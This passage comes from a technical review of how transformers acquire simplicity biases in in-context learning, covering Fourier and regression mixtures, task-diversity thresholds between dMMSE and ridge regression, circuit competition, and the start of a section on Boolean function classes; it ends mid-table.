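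Panwar and colleagues found that the transformer's error lay between those of two least-squares fits, one that used the true maximum frequency and one that used all ten frequencies. Neither fit is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture, because that predictor has to infer the class from the prompt. The experiment therefore does not establish that the transformer's preference has the right strength.

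A function with maximum frequency 4 has nine coefficients, so classes with higher maximum frequencies have no weight from the tenth example on, as in noiseless linear regression. Any difference between the transformer's predictions and the fit that uses the true maximum frequency is then the transformer's own error. The published error curve averages over all ten maximum frequencies, so it doesn't show whether this difference had disappeared by the tenth example.

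### A mixture that favours high frequencies

The third training distribution reversed the pattern. It had five classes, each containing all frequencies from some minimum up to 5. Frequency 5 was therefore in all five classes and frequency 1 in only one. On short prompts, the trained model strongly preferred frequencies close to 5.

This is the paper's best evidence that a trained transformer doesn't inherently favor low frequencies. If the architecture strongly favored smooth functions, a transformer trained on these tasks should at least have shown a weaker preference for high frequencies.

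But the model learned the reversed mixture much more slowly than the ordinary one. Training failed entirely when the reversed mixture had ten frequencies instead of five, although it had worked with the ordinary ten-frequency mixture. Panwar and colleagues suggest that simpler training distributions make training more efficient. Such a bias is part of in-weights learning and need not make the trained network favour simple functions in its prompts.

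### An exact test with two groups of functions

A mixture of two groups of linear functions allows a more precise comparison, because the posterior mean has an exact formula. The functions are the ten-dimensional ones described earlier, whose first weight is 3 in one group and −3 in the other.

Suppose a prompt has one example with label $y$, its first input entry is $x_1$, and the squares of the other nine entries add up to $s^2$. With equal shares in training, the odds in favour of the group with weight 3 are

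$$\exp\!\left(\frac{6\,x_1y}{s^2}\right).$$

With $x_1=1$, $y=3$ and $s^2=9$, the exponent is 2, which gives this group a probability of 0.88. The best estimate of the first weight is then $3\times0.88-3\times0.12$, or about 2.3.

The first weight recovered from the transformer's predictions followed this formula, starting close to 0 and moving towards 3 or −3 as evidence accumulated. Panwar and colleagues then built prompts in which $x_1$ was always 0, so the examples gave no information about the group. On these prompts the first weight stayed near 0 regardless of the number of examples.

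They also trained a model with two thirds of its functions from the group with weight 3. Its first weight started at 1, which is $3\times\tfrac23-3\times\tfrac13$, and stayed there on the uninformative prompts. Neither group is simpler, since the squared norms have the same distribution in both, but the model still came to prefer the group with weight 3 because it was more common.

### How training tasks make simple functions more probable

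A preference for simple functions can arise because simple features are common in the training tasks. In the Fourier mixture, low frequencies appear in more classes than high ones. This can also happen within a single class. Panwar and colleagues trained a model on 20-dimensional weight vectors whose variance in the $i$th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$, so it was 400 times as large in the first direction as in the last. The model's predictions closely matched the posterior mean, which fits the labels using the high-variance directions as far as possible.

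Class size can also create the preference, as it did for rotations and bijections, even when no feature is especially common. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) used a similar design for regression. Half of the training functions used all 20 dimensions, and half used two dimensions chosen at random. No dimension was more common than another, but two-dimensional functions make up a very small part of the space of linear functions.

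Both effects are present in the Fourier mixture. After one example, low frequencies are preferred only because they are common. After ten examples of a function with maximum frequency 4, the preference comes from class size, because the larger classes could have produced many other tenth labels.

The table lists the simplicity measure that corresponds to each training distribution. The Markov chain results come from Deora and colleagues, and the rest come from Panwar and colleagues.

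| Training tasks | Preferred among functions that fit | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weights, equal variances | Shortest weight vector | Squared norm |
| Normal weights, unequal variances | Vectors along the high-variance directions | Squared weights, each divided by its variance |
| Three of 20 weights nonzero | Sparse vectors | Number of active dimensions |
| Every weight +1 or −1 | Weights of equal size | Largest absolute weight |
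| 100 weights that form a matrix of rank 1 | Matrices of low rank | Rank |
| Fourier series, one class with ten frequencies | No frequency in particular | Squared norm of the coefficients |
| Fourier series, ten classes that all contain frequency 1 | Low frequencies | Maximum frequency |
| Fourier series, five classes that all contain frequency 5 | High frequencies | None (the preference is for complexity) |
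| Markov chains of orders 1 and 3 | Order 1, if the prompt fits it | Markov order |

Like Lasso for sparse vectors, two of the other comparison methods only approximate the posterior mean on prompts of ordinary length. For weights of +1 or −1, Panwar and colleagues minimised the largest absolute weight. For matrices, they minimised the sum of the singular values, a standard substitute for rank. A 24-layer transformer had lower error than this second method.

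### Functions between and beyond the training classes

After 16 examples, Yadlowsky and colleagues' model trained on a mix of sparse and dense functions predicted each class about as well as a model trained only on that class. Most other proportions of the two classes in the training mix gave similar results.

They then tested functions with an intermediate number of nonzero weights, which the training mixture did not contain. With about four nonzero weights, the mixed model's predictions fell between those of the sparse and dense specialists. The Bayes-optimal predictor would instead match the dense specialist. It would give the sparse class zero probability, because no function with two nonzero weights fits 16 noiseless examples of a function with four. The transformer was therefore closer to the sparse solution than its training tasks justify. It may have learned to judge how nearly sparse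 a function is, since the training loss never penalised it for this on such prompts.

Functions further from the training classes gave no comparable result. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on lines and cosine waves of one variable, then gave it examples from weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when the line or the wave dominated the sum, but erratic when both contributed substantially. No single line or wave fits such a prompt, so Bayes' rule gives no answer either. In another test, the frequency of the training waves averaged 1 and exceeded 5 less than once in ten million functions. The model predicted well at moderately rare frequencies but failed at extremely rare ones.

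### When test tasks differ from training tasks

A preference that comes from the training tasks helps only if the test tasks resemble them. Suppose the first of two weights had variance 4 in training and the second had variance 1. If a noiseless prompt contains the input $(1,1)$ with label 1, the Bayes-optimal weights are $(0.8,0.2)$, as calculated earlier. The expected squared error on a standard normal query is 0.08 if the true weights are $(1,0)$, but 1.28 if they are $(0,1)$, which is 16 times as large.

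Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive a general version of this result for linear attention, a simplified form of the operation in transformers. One part of their error formula depends on how the training and test tasks are aligned:

$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K).$$

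Here $C_{\text{test}}$ is the covariance matrix of the test weight vectors. The matrix $\mathcal K$ depends on the training tasks, the prompt length and the noise. It is smallest along the direction in which the training vectors varied most, so test tasks along that direction add the least error.

The measure also predicted the errors of a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across many test distributions. A simpler measure, which replaces $\mathcal K$ with the inverse of the training covariance, reached 0.96, so most of the effect comes from how much each direction varied in training.

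A model can do better on a narrower set of tasks than on the distribution it trained on. For a fixed total variance, the error is lowest when all test vectors lie along the strongest training direction. Training on the test distribution is also not always best. Letey and colleagues find that when there are few distinct training tasks, concentrating them on fewer directions can reduce the error, although too much concentration increases it. A stronger preference for simple functions than the test tasks justify can therefore be useful when training tasks are scarce.

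Training on a broader range of tasks weakens the preference, at a price. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, bound the average distance between the true task $\theta^*$ and the tasks that a Bayes-optimal predictor considers likely after $T$ observations:

$$\text{average distance}\le\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}+O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right).$$

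The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, determines how one measures the distance, and $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the density of the true task in the training distribution. As in the coding argument, the logarithm is the length of the task's description for someone who knows that distribution. It has no fixed relation to the task's simplicity.

For a single weight, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance, so extreme values are more likely.

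| Distance of the true weight from the mean | $\log 1/\pi$ under the normal distribution | $\log 1/\pi$ under the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.9 nats | 3.7 nats |
| 10 standard deviations | 50.9 nats | 9.7 nats |

A normal distribution thus makes large weights extremely improbable, while the t-distribution makes them much more probable and some moderate ones slightly less so. The results of Azizian and Hasan's regression experiments fit this pattern. Transformers trained on normal weights had the lowest error when the test tasks were close to the training mean, and those trained on heavier-tailed weights did better when the test tasks were far away. The advantage on distant tasks required an unlimited supply of training tasks. It disappeared when there were few, because transformers need more tasks to learn a distribution with extreme values.

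### Do transformers add a preference of their own?

The conclusion that transformers add no bias depends on the model being large enough and well enough trained, and even in the experiments of Panwar and colleagues, some models were not. On the single Fourier class, models with 18 and 21 layers matched the Bayes-optimal predictor much better than the standard 12-layer model did. On functions built from steps of different widths, the 12-layer model had an error of 0.18 after 32 examples, compared with 0.07 for both the Bayes-optimal predictor and a 24-layer model. On sums of cosines with random frequencies and ten-dimensional inputs, the transformer barely improved after about 15 examples and remained far worse than least squares.

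These errors don't show a preference for simple functions, since a model can be inaccurate without favouring them. The first attempt at mixing dense and sparse regression is more informative, because it produced a clear preference for the wrong class. The model followed least squares on both kinds of prompt, as if all functions were dense. Labels from dense functions had a variance of 20 and labels from sparse functions only 3, so the dense functions probably dominated the loss.

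Either rescaling the labels to equal variance or raising the share of sparse functions to 87% solved the problem. With that share but without the gradual training schedule, the model still had too little preference for sparse functions after 500,000 steps and treated all functions as dense. By 800,000 steps, it had learned both classes.

Small models failed in the same direction. On Yadlowsky and colleagues' mixture of dense and sparse functions, a model with 1.2 million weights did about as well as one with 9.5 million on dense prompts but much worse on sparse ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that a network with limited capacity or training learns whichever hypothesis is easiest for it to compute, whether simple or complex.

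Feder and Urbanke provide some of the most precise evidence that larger models inherit the preference from their training tasks. They trained models on two families of 64-symbol Markov chains. In one family, some symbols were common after every preceding symbol, and the other had no such pattern. They then measured predictions when a symbol appeared for the first time, so nothing in the prompt showed what usually followed it. Each model predicted common symbols only if its training tasks had them. In one test, after 64 symbols, the model for the first family predicted the next symbol 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess, while the model for the second gained less than 0.0005 bits.

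The assumptions a transformer picks up from its training tasks persist even when they are wrong. Feder and Urbanke also trained a model on sequences generated by two independent Markov chains whose transition tables stayed fixed throughout each sequence. In the test, both chains switched to new tables after 256 symbols. By symbol 1,024, the switch was still adding 0.350 bits per symbol to the transformer's loss, close to the 0.345 bits they had calculated for a Bayesian predictor that assumes a constant source.

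*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) assigns transformers a bias of their own, but towards simple prediction procedures, which need not return simple functions. It models training as a choice between whole procedures. The prior probability of a procedure $Q$ is proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where $K(Q)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity and $\beta$ adjusts for how hard it is to implement in a transformer. Simple procedures therefore have an advantage before training starts. The paper assumes this bias instead of deriving it from the network.

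*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) uses "frequency" to describe patterns in a pretrained transformer's internal representations, not waves in the functions it predicts, so it does not directly contradict the Fourier results. Its proof assumes that attention has certain properties but does not explain how training would produce them, so it cannot separate the influence of the architecture from that of the training data.

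Architecture affects how well a model uses its prompt. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with several types of attention on regression prompts whose inputs were correlated with one another. When the query was also correlated with the earlier inputs, ordinary attention benefited much more than linear attention, although the tasks were the same. The training tasks alone therefore do not determine the predictions, though a difference in accuracy is not by itself evidence of a preference for simple functions.

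Panwar and colleagues' conclusion also assumes a new function for every prompt. When they trained on a fixed list of tasks or function classes, their transformers sometimes generalised beyond the list, which the Bayes-optimal predictor for that list would not do. (Some of these models later lost the ability as training continued.)

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a related departure from Bayes-optimal prediction when they varied the diversity of the linear training functions rather than their number. With low diversity, the transformer could learn new functions only within the training distribution. Above a certain level of diversity, it switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions. A Bayes-optimal predictor gives no weight to functions outside its training distribution, so the transformer had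 acquired a broader prior than its training tasks justified.

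## What happens when the training tasks are limited in number?

Most of the experiments so far used a newly drawn function for each training prompt, so there was no fixed set of tasks to memorise. If the prompts instead reuse a fixed list of $M$ weight vectors, a predictor can lower its training loss by assuming each prompt comes from one of them. A transformer that still predicts as if any weight vector were possible then has a prior that differs from the distribution of its training tasks.

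### Two predictors for the same list

The Bayes-optimal predictor for such a list is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It averages the stored vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ and gives more weight to those that fit the examples better. If all the vectors are equally common in training and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate after $k$ examples is

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-w^{(l)\top}x_j)^2\big)}\;w^{(i)} .$$

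The alternative is ridge regression, which needs no list because it is optimal when the weights come from a normal distribution.

Suppose each task has a single weight, the list contains only $+1$ and $-1$, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt has one example with input 1 and label 0.5. The label differs from the prediction of task $+1$ by 0.5 and from that of task $-1$ by 1.5, so the two exponentials are $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$. Task $+1$ is about 55 times as probable, and the dMMSE estimate is $0.982-0.018$, or about 0.96. The ridge estimate is $0.5/(1+0.25)=0.4$.

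The next table gives the expected squared error of both estimates after one example with input 1.

| Source of the true weight | dMMSE | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| The list ($+1$ or $-1$) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A standard normal distribution | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Training on the list rewards only the accuracy in the first row, so dMMSE has the lower training loss. Adding examples to the prompt does not correct its errors on new tasks. If the true weight is 0.5, for example, the ridge estimate approaches 0.5 as the prompt grows, while the dMMSE estimate approaches 1, the nearest weight in the list.

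As the list gets longer, the stored vectors fill the space more densely and dMMSE approaches ridge regression, but in several dimensions this takes a very long list. By a rough calculation, the nearest of 32,768 random vectors in eight dimensions is almost one unit away from a typical new vector. With 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the ridge regression estimate is within about half a unit of the new vector.

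### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They used eight dimensions, up to 16 examples per prompt and the same noise variance. Their base model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, but its weight vector came from the list.

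With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error was close to dMMSE's on those tasks and far above ridge regression's on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew further, the transformer's predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much faster than dMMSE's did. The transformer became much more accurate than dMMSE on new tasks and somewhat less accurate on the training tasks, even though the loss measured only error on the training tasks.

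An undertrained transformer could show the same pattern, so Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences while keeping each list of tasks fixed. More training on the same tasks should bring a model closer to dMMSE, and it did for lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks. For lists of 32,768 tasks or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression instead. They call this reversal point the task-diversity threshold. The threshold was the same when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

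They also tested weight vectors on the path between two training vectors. With 32 training tasks, the transformer matched dMMSE along the whole path, so it did badly in the middle. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression even there.

The threshold depends on the model and on the problem:

| Transformer | Dimensions of the task | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 8 | about 2,900 |
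| 8 layers | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 12 layers | 8 | about 16,000 |
| 12 layers | 16 | about 33,000 |
| 12 layers | 32 | about 66,000 |

Making the four-layer model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the eight-layer model had no visible effect. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every training step, lowered the threshold. It also made the predictions above the threshold less similar to those of ridge regression, so it did not simply improve generalisation.

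### A prior that the list does not contain

In the earlier experiments, the training tasks could usually explain a preference for simple functions. Here the training tasks are a known list and the best predictor for them has an exact formula, yet a large model with ample training data still makes predictions that differ from the formula's. The threshold is therefore the clearest sign so far of a preference that does not come from the training distribution.

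Ridge regression is a simpler procedure than dMMSE, because a few lines of algebra replace a table of thousands of vectors, but it does not always return smaller weights. In the one-dimensional example, ridge regression gives the smaller estimate when the label is 0.5 (0.4 versus 0.96). When the label is 2, ridge regression gives 1.6, while dMMSE stays at 1 because its list of tasks contains nothing larger. The two predictors differ in which tasks they allow, so a preference for ridge regression is not a preference for small weights.

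The training data contained some information about the normal distribution, because the computer had drawn the list from it. A statistician who saw 32,768 such vectors would probably treat them as a sample from a smooth population. Above the threshold, the transformer does something similar. The population need not be normal. When Raventós and colleagues drew the list from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, they found a threshold in the same range. Above it, more training improved the predictions for new tasks from that distribution.

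The comparison of posteriors by predictive Monte Carlo, described earlier, also showed a shift from the list of training tasks towards the normal distribution as the list grew.

A transformer can also learn a broader prior than its training tasks justify even when the number of tasks is not limited, as Goddard and colleagues' models did. Suppose training weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a prompt comes from a task with weight 2. The Bayes-optimal estimate cannot exceed 1, however many training tasks there are, so a transformer that answers correctly must have extended its prior beyond that range.

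### Ridge regression first, the list later

Panwar and colleagues noticed that some transformers trained on a list of intermediate length first became good at new tasks and then got worse at them, which they called forgetting. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, calling it "transient ridge". They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on eight-dimensional tasks. Each longer list contained all the tasks of the shorter ones, so they could compare all the models on a task that every model had seen.

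Models trained on very few tasks converged directly to dMMSE. With roughly 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the model specialised in its training tasks. Models trained on 182 or 256 tasks finished between dMMSE and ridge regression, and those trained on 362 or more approached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues also looked for the detour without assuming in advance what the models would learn. They recorded all the models' predictions on the same 512 prompts throughout training and extracted the main directions in which these predictions changed. One direction corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although the analysis had used neither predictor. Along this direction, lists of intermediate length pulled the models towards ridge regression before they turned to dMMSE. (The two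 leading directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, so much else was changing as well.)

Their figure of 362 tasks is far below the thresholds of Raventós and colleagues, but it measures something different. It is the number of tasks at which a fully trained model resembles ridge regression, whereas the thresholds are where additional training stops moving a model towards dMMSE. The two studies also used different architectures and noise levels, and no single number of tasks is enough for every transformer to generalise.

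### Trading loss against complexity

A theory of this behaviour must explain why the model first learns ridge regression, despite its higher training loss, and why it later moves away from it. Panwar and colleagues had suggested a bias towards simplicity, which addresses only the first question. Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off that changes during training. They take it from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that applies Bayesian inference to models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

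In this theory, the posterior probability of a solution after $n$ training sequences depends mainly on the cost

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n ,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. The solution with the lower cost is more probable. The coefficient acts as a count of effective parameters. It is low if one can change many of the network's weights without raising the loss, and high if the solution requires precise values.

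Suppose that dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a coefficient 20 higher. Ridge regression then has the lower cost up to about 20,000 sequences, and dMMSE has the lower cost beyond that. If a longer list halves the difference in loss, the crossover moves to about 43,000 sequences. A longer list should also raise the coefficient of dMMSE, which would delay the crossover further.

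The measurements support part of this account. Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rose. For models that had learned dMMSE, the estimate grew as the task list got longer, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the list length where the detour began. But it stopped growing above 32 tasks, which the theory had not predicted. They suspect that those models had learned only an approximation to dMMSE. The account is also qualitative. It gives the order of events but not the training step at which a given model will change course.

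Another problem is that $n\ell$ grows faster than $\log n$, so dMMSE should eventually be favored for every list of tasks, however small the difference in loss. Yet the models trained on 362 or more tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including too little training, limited capacity, a loss of flexibility late in training, and gradient descent not following the Bayesian rule, but they reach no firm conclusion.

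Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues turn a similar trade-off into numerical predictions in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They describe a transformer's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, which is dMMSE in the case of regression, and a generalising one, which is ridge regression. With a weight of 0.3 on dMMSE, the one-dimensional example would give $0.3\times0.96+0.7\times0.4$, or about 0.57. After $N$ training steps, the log odds of the memorising predictor are

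$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and the two $K$ terms are the predictors' complexities. The exponent $\alpha$ reflects the diminishing benefit of further training, $\gamma$ scales the evidence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly complexity counts.

Wurgaft and colleagues measure a predictor's complexity as the size of a compressed file containing its Python code and any data the code needs. The file for dMMSE includes the list of tasks, so it grows with each additional task, while the file for ridge regression stays the same size. Unlike the local learning coefficient, this measure does not depend on a network's weights, so they can calculate it for an ideal predictor without training a network.

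The researchers tested the formula on regression, classification and predicting draws from an urn. They varied the number of tasks from 4 to 4,096, as well as the network's width, the prompt length and the number of dimensions. For each of 72 combinations of these settings, they fitted the formula's three free parameters to 80% of the training conditions and held back the rest. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Dropping any of the three parameters made the fit worse.

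The formula also predicts when a model should switch from generalising to memorising:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time. The switching time should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, and it did in the urn experiments. The researchers trained for 10 million steps with 512 urns, compared with 100,000 steps for lists of up to 128 urns. The last two switches deviated from the predicted times because the models moved towards memorisation more slowly than the formula implies.

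A fit this close is good evidence that a trade-off of this form describes training. It is weaker evidence that compressed file size is the right measure of complexity. The formula failed in three classification conditions until Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five. Their file sizes also leave out the software library that both predictors use, although some of its operations may be much harder for a transformer than others. The exponent $\beta$ fell as the networks became wider, so wider networks penalised complexity less. The strength of the preference therefore depends on the particular network and has to be measured.

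Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only makes a transformer more like ridge regression. In their regression models with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to ridge regression kept shrinking, but the distance to dMMSE shrank faster. If the distance to ridge regression falls from 2 to 1 while the distance to dMMSE falls from 8 to 4, the model is still closer to ridge regression, but the difference between the two distances has halved. Both groups' observations can therefore be correct for the training lengths they tried. They disagree about unlimited training, where Wurgaft and colleagues expect the model to end up closer to dMMSE unless the two predictors have become almost identical on the training tasks.

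### Competition between circuits

The same change can also occur because some computations are faster to learn. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on a fixed list of Markov chains and identified four procedures. A model can either recall the chains in the list or estimate probabilities from the prompt, and in both cases it can use either single-symbol or bigram counts. They described each model as a mixture of the four and fitted the mixture weights separately for every point in training and every number of chains. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that this requires more than 900 fitted numbers for a typical set of experiments, and it cannot predict conditions that nobody has fitted. The formula that Wurgaft and colleagues propose requires only three fitted numbers, but it covers only two procedures.

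Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the four procedures in a two-layer transformer and traced the circuit behind each. The chains had ten symbols. Every model first learned to predict from how often each symbol had occurred in the prompt. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognise those chains, while models trained on more switched abruptly to bigram counts, which also work for new chains.

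With about 94 training chains, the outcome depended on the models' random starting weights. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models that differed only in these weights. Some developed the bigram circuit early, and the others did not develop it within 50,000 steps. The researchers explain this as a race between two circuits. The circuit that predicts better early in training gains more influence on the output and so receives larger updates, while the other circuit's updates shrink. The circuit that wins does not necessarily have the lower final loss.

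Two experiments tested the explanation by changing how quickly the network learned the competing procedures, without altering its architecture. Slowing the growth of the bigram circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed for generalisation. Speeding up memorisation, by giving part of the network the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, raised the number about tenfold. A theory based only on the complexity of the two procedures would not predict the effect of the slowdown, because the slowdown changed neither procedure.

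With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the models learned the bigram circuit first but later drifted from bigram counts to their memorised list. The time this took grew in proportion to $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$ for $K$ chains, so it would be four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. Above roughly 7,000 chains, the models should generalise indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit to storage capacity, since 7,000 chains with ten symbols have 630,000 free probabilities. The limit is an extrapolation, because no experiment can show that a model will never change.

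A transformer can also keep both abilities at once. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, three common tasks made up 90% of the training sequences and a varying number of rare tasks shared the rest. With many rare tasks, the network's internal representations of new tasks moved into directions almost perpendicular to those encoding the common tasks. To check that the network used both sets of directions, the researchers erased each set in turn. The table shows how much of the benefit of having examples in the prompt each erasure removed for linear regression.

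| Directions erased | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Those that encode the common tasks | 83.6% | −1.0% |
| Those that support new tasks | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Erasing random directions instead had almost no effect. The two procedures therefore rely on largely separate parts of the network's representation, and a model can recall familiar tasks while generalising to unfamiliar ones.

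### When the architecture cannot store the list

Linear attention makes the question easier to analyse. The simplest linear-attention layer averages $y_jx_j$ over the examples, multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, and takes the dot product with the query. Because the squared error is quadratic in the true weight vector, the best matrix depends on the training tasks only through the average of $ww^\top$. In one dimension this is the average of $w^2$, which is 1 both for the list of $+1$ and $-1$ and for the standard normal distribution. A layer trained on the list would therefore make the same predictions as one trained on unlimited normal tasks. It generalises because it cannot store the list, so its behaviour is not evidence of a preference.

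In higher dimensions, such a layer can still specialise if there are few tasks. Two weight vectors in a hundred dimensions span only a plane, and the layer can lower its loss by discarding the other 98 directions. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory in *Asymptotic Theory of In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*. Wurgaft and colleagues report that this theory gives a second-order phase transition as the number of tasks grows: the solution changes continuously, but its rate of change jumps at the threshold. An ordinary transformer can represent dMMSE much more closely than such a layer can, so the theory does not explain why it would learn ridge regression instead.

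*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, whose internal features are fixed, with one that learns its features. The target functions depend on the input through a single weighted sum, and the number of training tasks varies from 24 to 192 in 24 dimensions. For both learners, more tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones. The kernel learner became worse at its training tasks as their number grew, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

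Task diversity can also change how quickly a model learns. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which training on several kinds of function at once, such as linear and quadratic, shortened the initial period when the model made no progress. The paper itself analyses linear attention trained on weight vectors from a mixture of normal distributions, because there was no clear theory of when diversity helps.

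### Too little training or too little storage

Limited training could produce the apparent preference for simplicity in ordinary transformers. If the total number of sequences is fixed, adding tasks leaves fewer sequences for each one, and the network may not see any one task often enough to memorise it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tested this by keeping the amount of data per rare task constant as the number of tasks grew. The shift to generalisation then disappeared over the range that the researchers could test. With the original data split, wider networks or longer training only moved the shift to a larger number of tasks.

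Raventós and colleagues found evidence against simple undertraining when they trained their four-layer model for four times as many steps, to about a billion sequences in all. With 4,096 tasks, just above the threshold, the model saw about 250,000 sequences per task and still showed no sign of turning towards dMMSE. With up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which a model came closest to ridge regression grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Above that number the pattern broke down, and the models in the longest runs kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. These results do not rule out a turn towards dMMSE after many more steps.

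The evidence on storage is also mixed. The eight-layer model has about eight times as many weights as the four-layer one, and its threshold is about eight times as high, as one would expect if memory were the limit. But the threshold also rose with the number of dimensions, whereas a fixed storage limit would have lowered it, because vectors with more dimensions take more numbers to store. With the same 12-layer model, going from 8 to 32 dimensions multiplied the threshold by four and the amount of data in the list by sixteen.

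Neither limit alone explains why ridge regression takes the place of dMMSE. A network that could not store every vector exactly might keep a blurred version of the list. Raventós and colleagues built such a predictor by replacing each stored vector with a small normal distribution around it, choosing the amount of blur that gave the best results on new tasks. With 8,192 or more tasks, the transformer still did better. They also found that four-layer models trained on about 8,192 tasks or more had weights similar to those of models trained on unlimited tasks. Averaging the weights of a model trained on a long list with those of a model trained on unlimited tasks barely raised the training loss, whereas with shorter lists the loss rose sharply. Training on a long list thus leads to much the same solution as training on the whole population, even though a solution with lower loss exists.

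## Which Boolean functions can transformers learn in context?

Nearly every transformer in the regression and Markov chain experiments learned some useful way to infer a task from its prompt, but transformers have learned none for some classes of Boolean functions. A model that hasn't learned to find functions that fit its prompt can't favour the simple ones among them, so a simplicity preference can be studied only on classes the model can learn.

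### The function classes

Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on eleven classes of Boolean functions, one class at a time. The table defines the main types, where $x_i$ is the $i$th bit of the input.

| Class | The output is 1 if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | every listed condition holds | $x_1$ AND NOT $x_3$ |
| Disjunction | at least one listed condition holds | $x_1$ OR NOT $x_3$ |
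| Three-term DNF | at least one of three conjunctions holds | ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR ($x_4$ AND NOT $x_5$) OR $x_6$ |
| Three-clause CNF | all of three disjunctions hold | ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND ($x_4$ OR NOT $x_5$) AND $x_6$ |
| Majority | more than half of certain bits are 1 | at least two of $x_1$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are 1 |
| Threshold function | a sum of bits, some with a minus sign, exceeds a cutoff | $x_1+x_4-x_6>1$, with bits written as $-1$ and $+1$ |
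| Parity | an odd number of certain bits are 1 | exactly one of $x_2$ and $x_5$ is 1 |

DNF and CNF stand for disjunctive and conjunctive normal form. Parity-(10,2) is the class of parities of two bits out of ten, and Parity-20 is the class of parities of any subset of 20 bits.

### The 2023 results

For most classes, each input bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. With such inputs, a model that always answered 0 would have been right more than 99% of the time on a typical conjunction. Each of the 28 bits had a 30% chance of appearing in the conjunction, so a typical one had about eight conditions and gave 1 on only about one random input in 256. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore changed 30% of the inputs in each prompt so that the conjunction gave 1 on them, and made similar changes for a few other classes.

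The next table shows percent accuracy on the last input of each prompt, averaged over 1,280 prompts. The feedforward network, a basic network without attention, learned by updating its weights on the examples of a single function. The Hyena architecture replaces attention with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier positions.

| Class | Bits | Inputs in prompt | Constant answer | Nearest neighbour | Feedforward network | LSTM | Hyena | Transformer |
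|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
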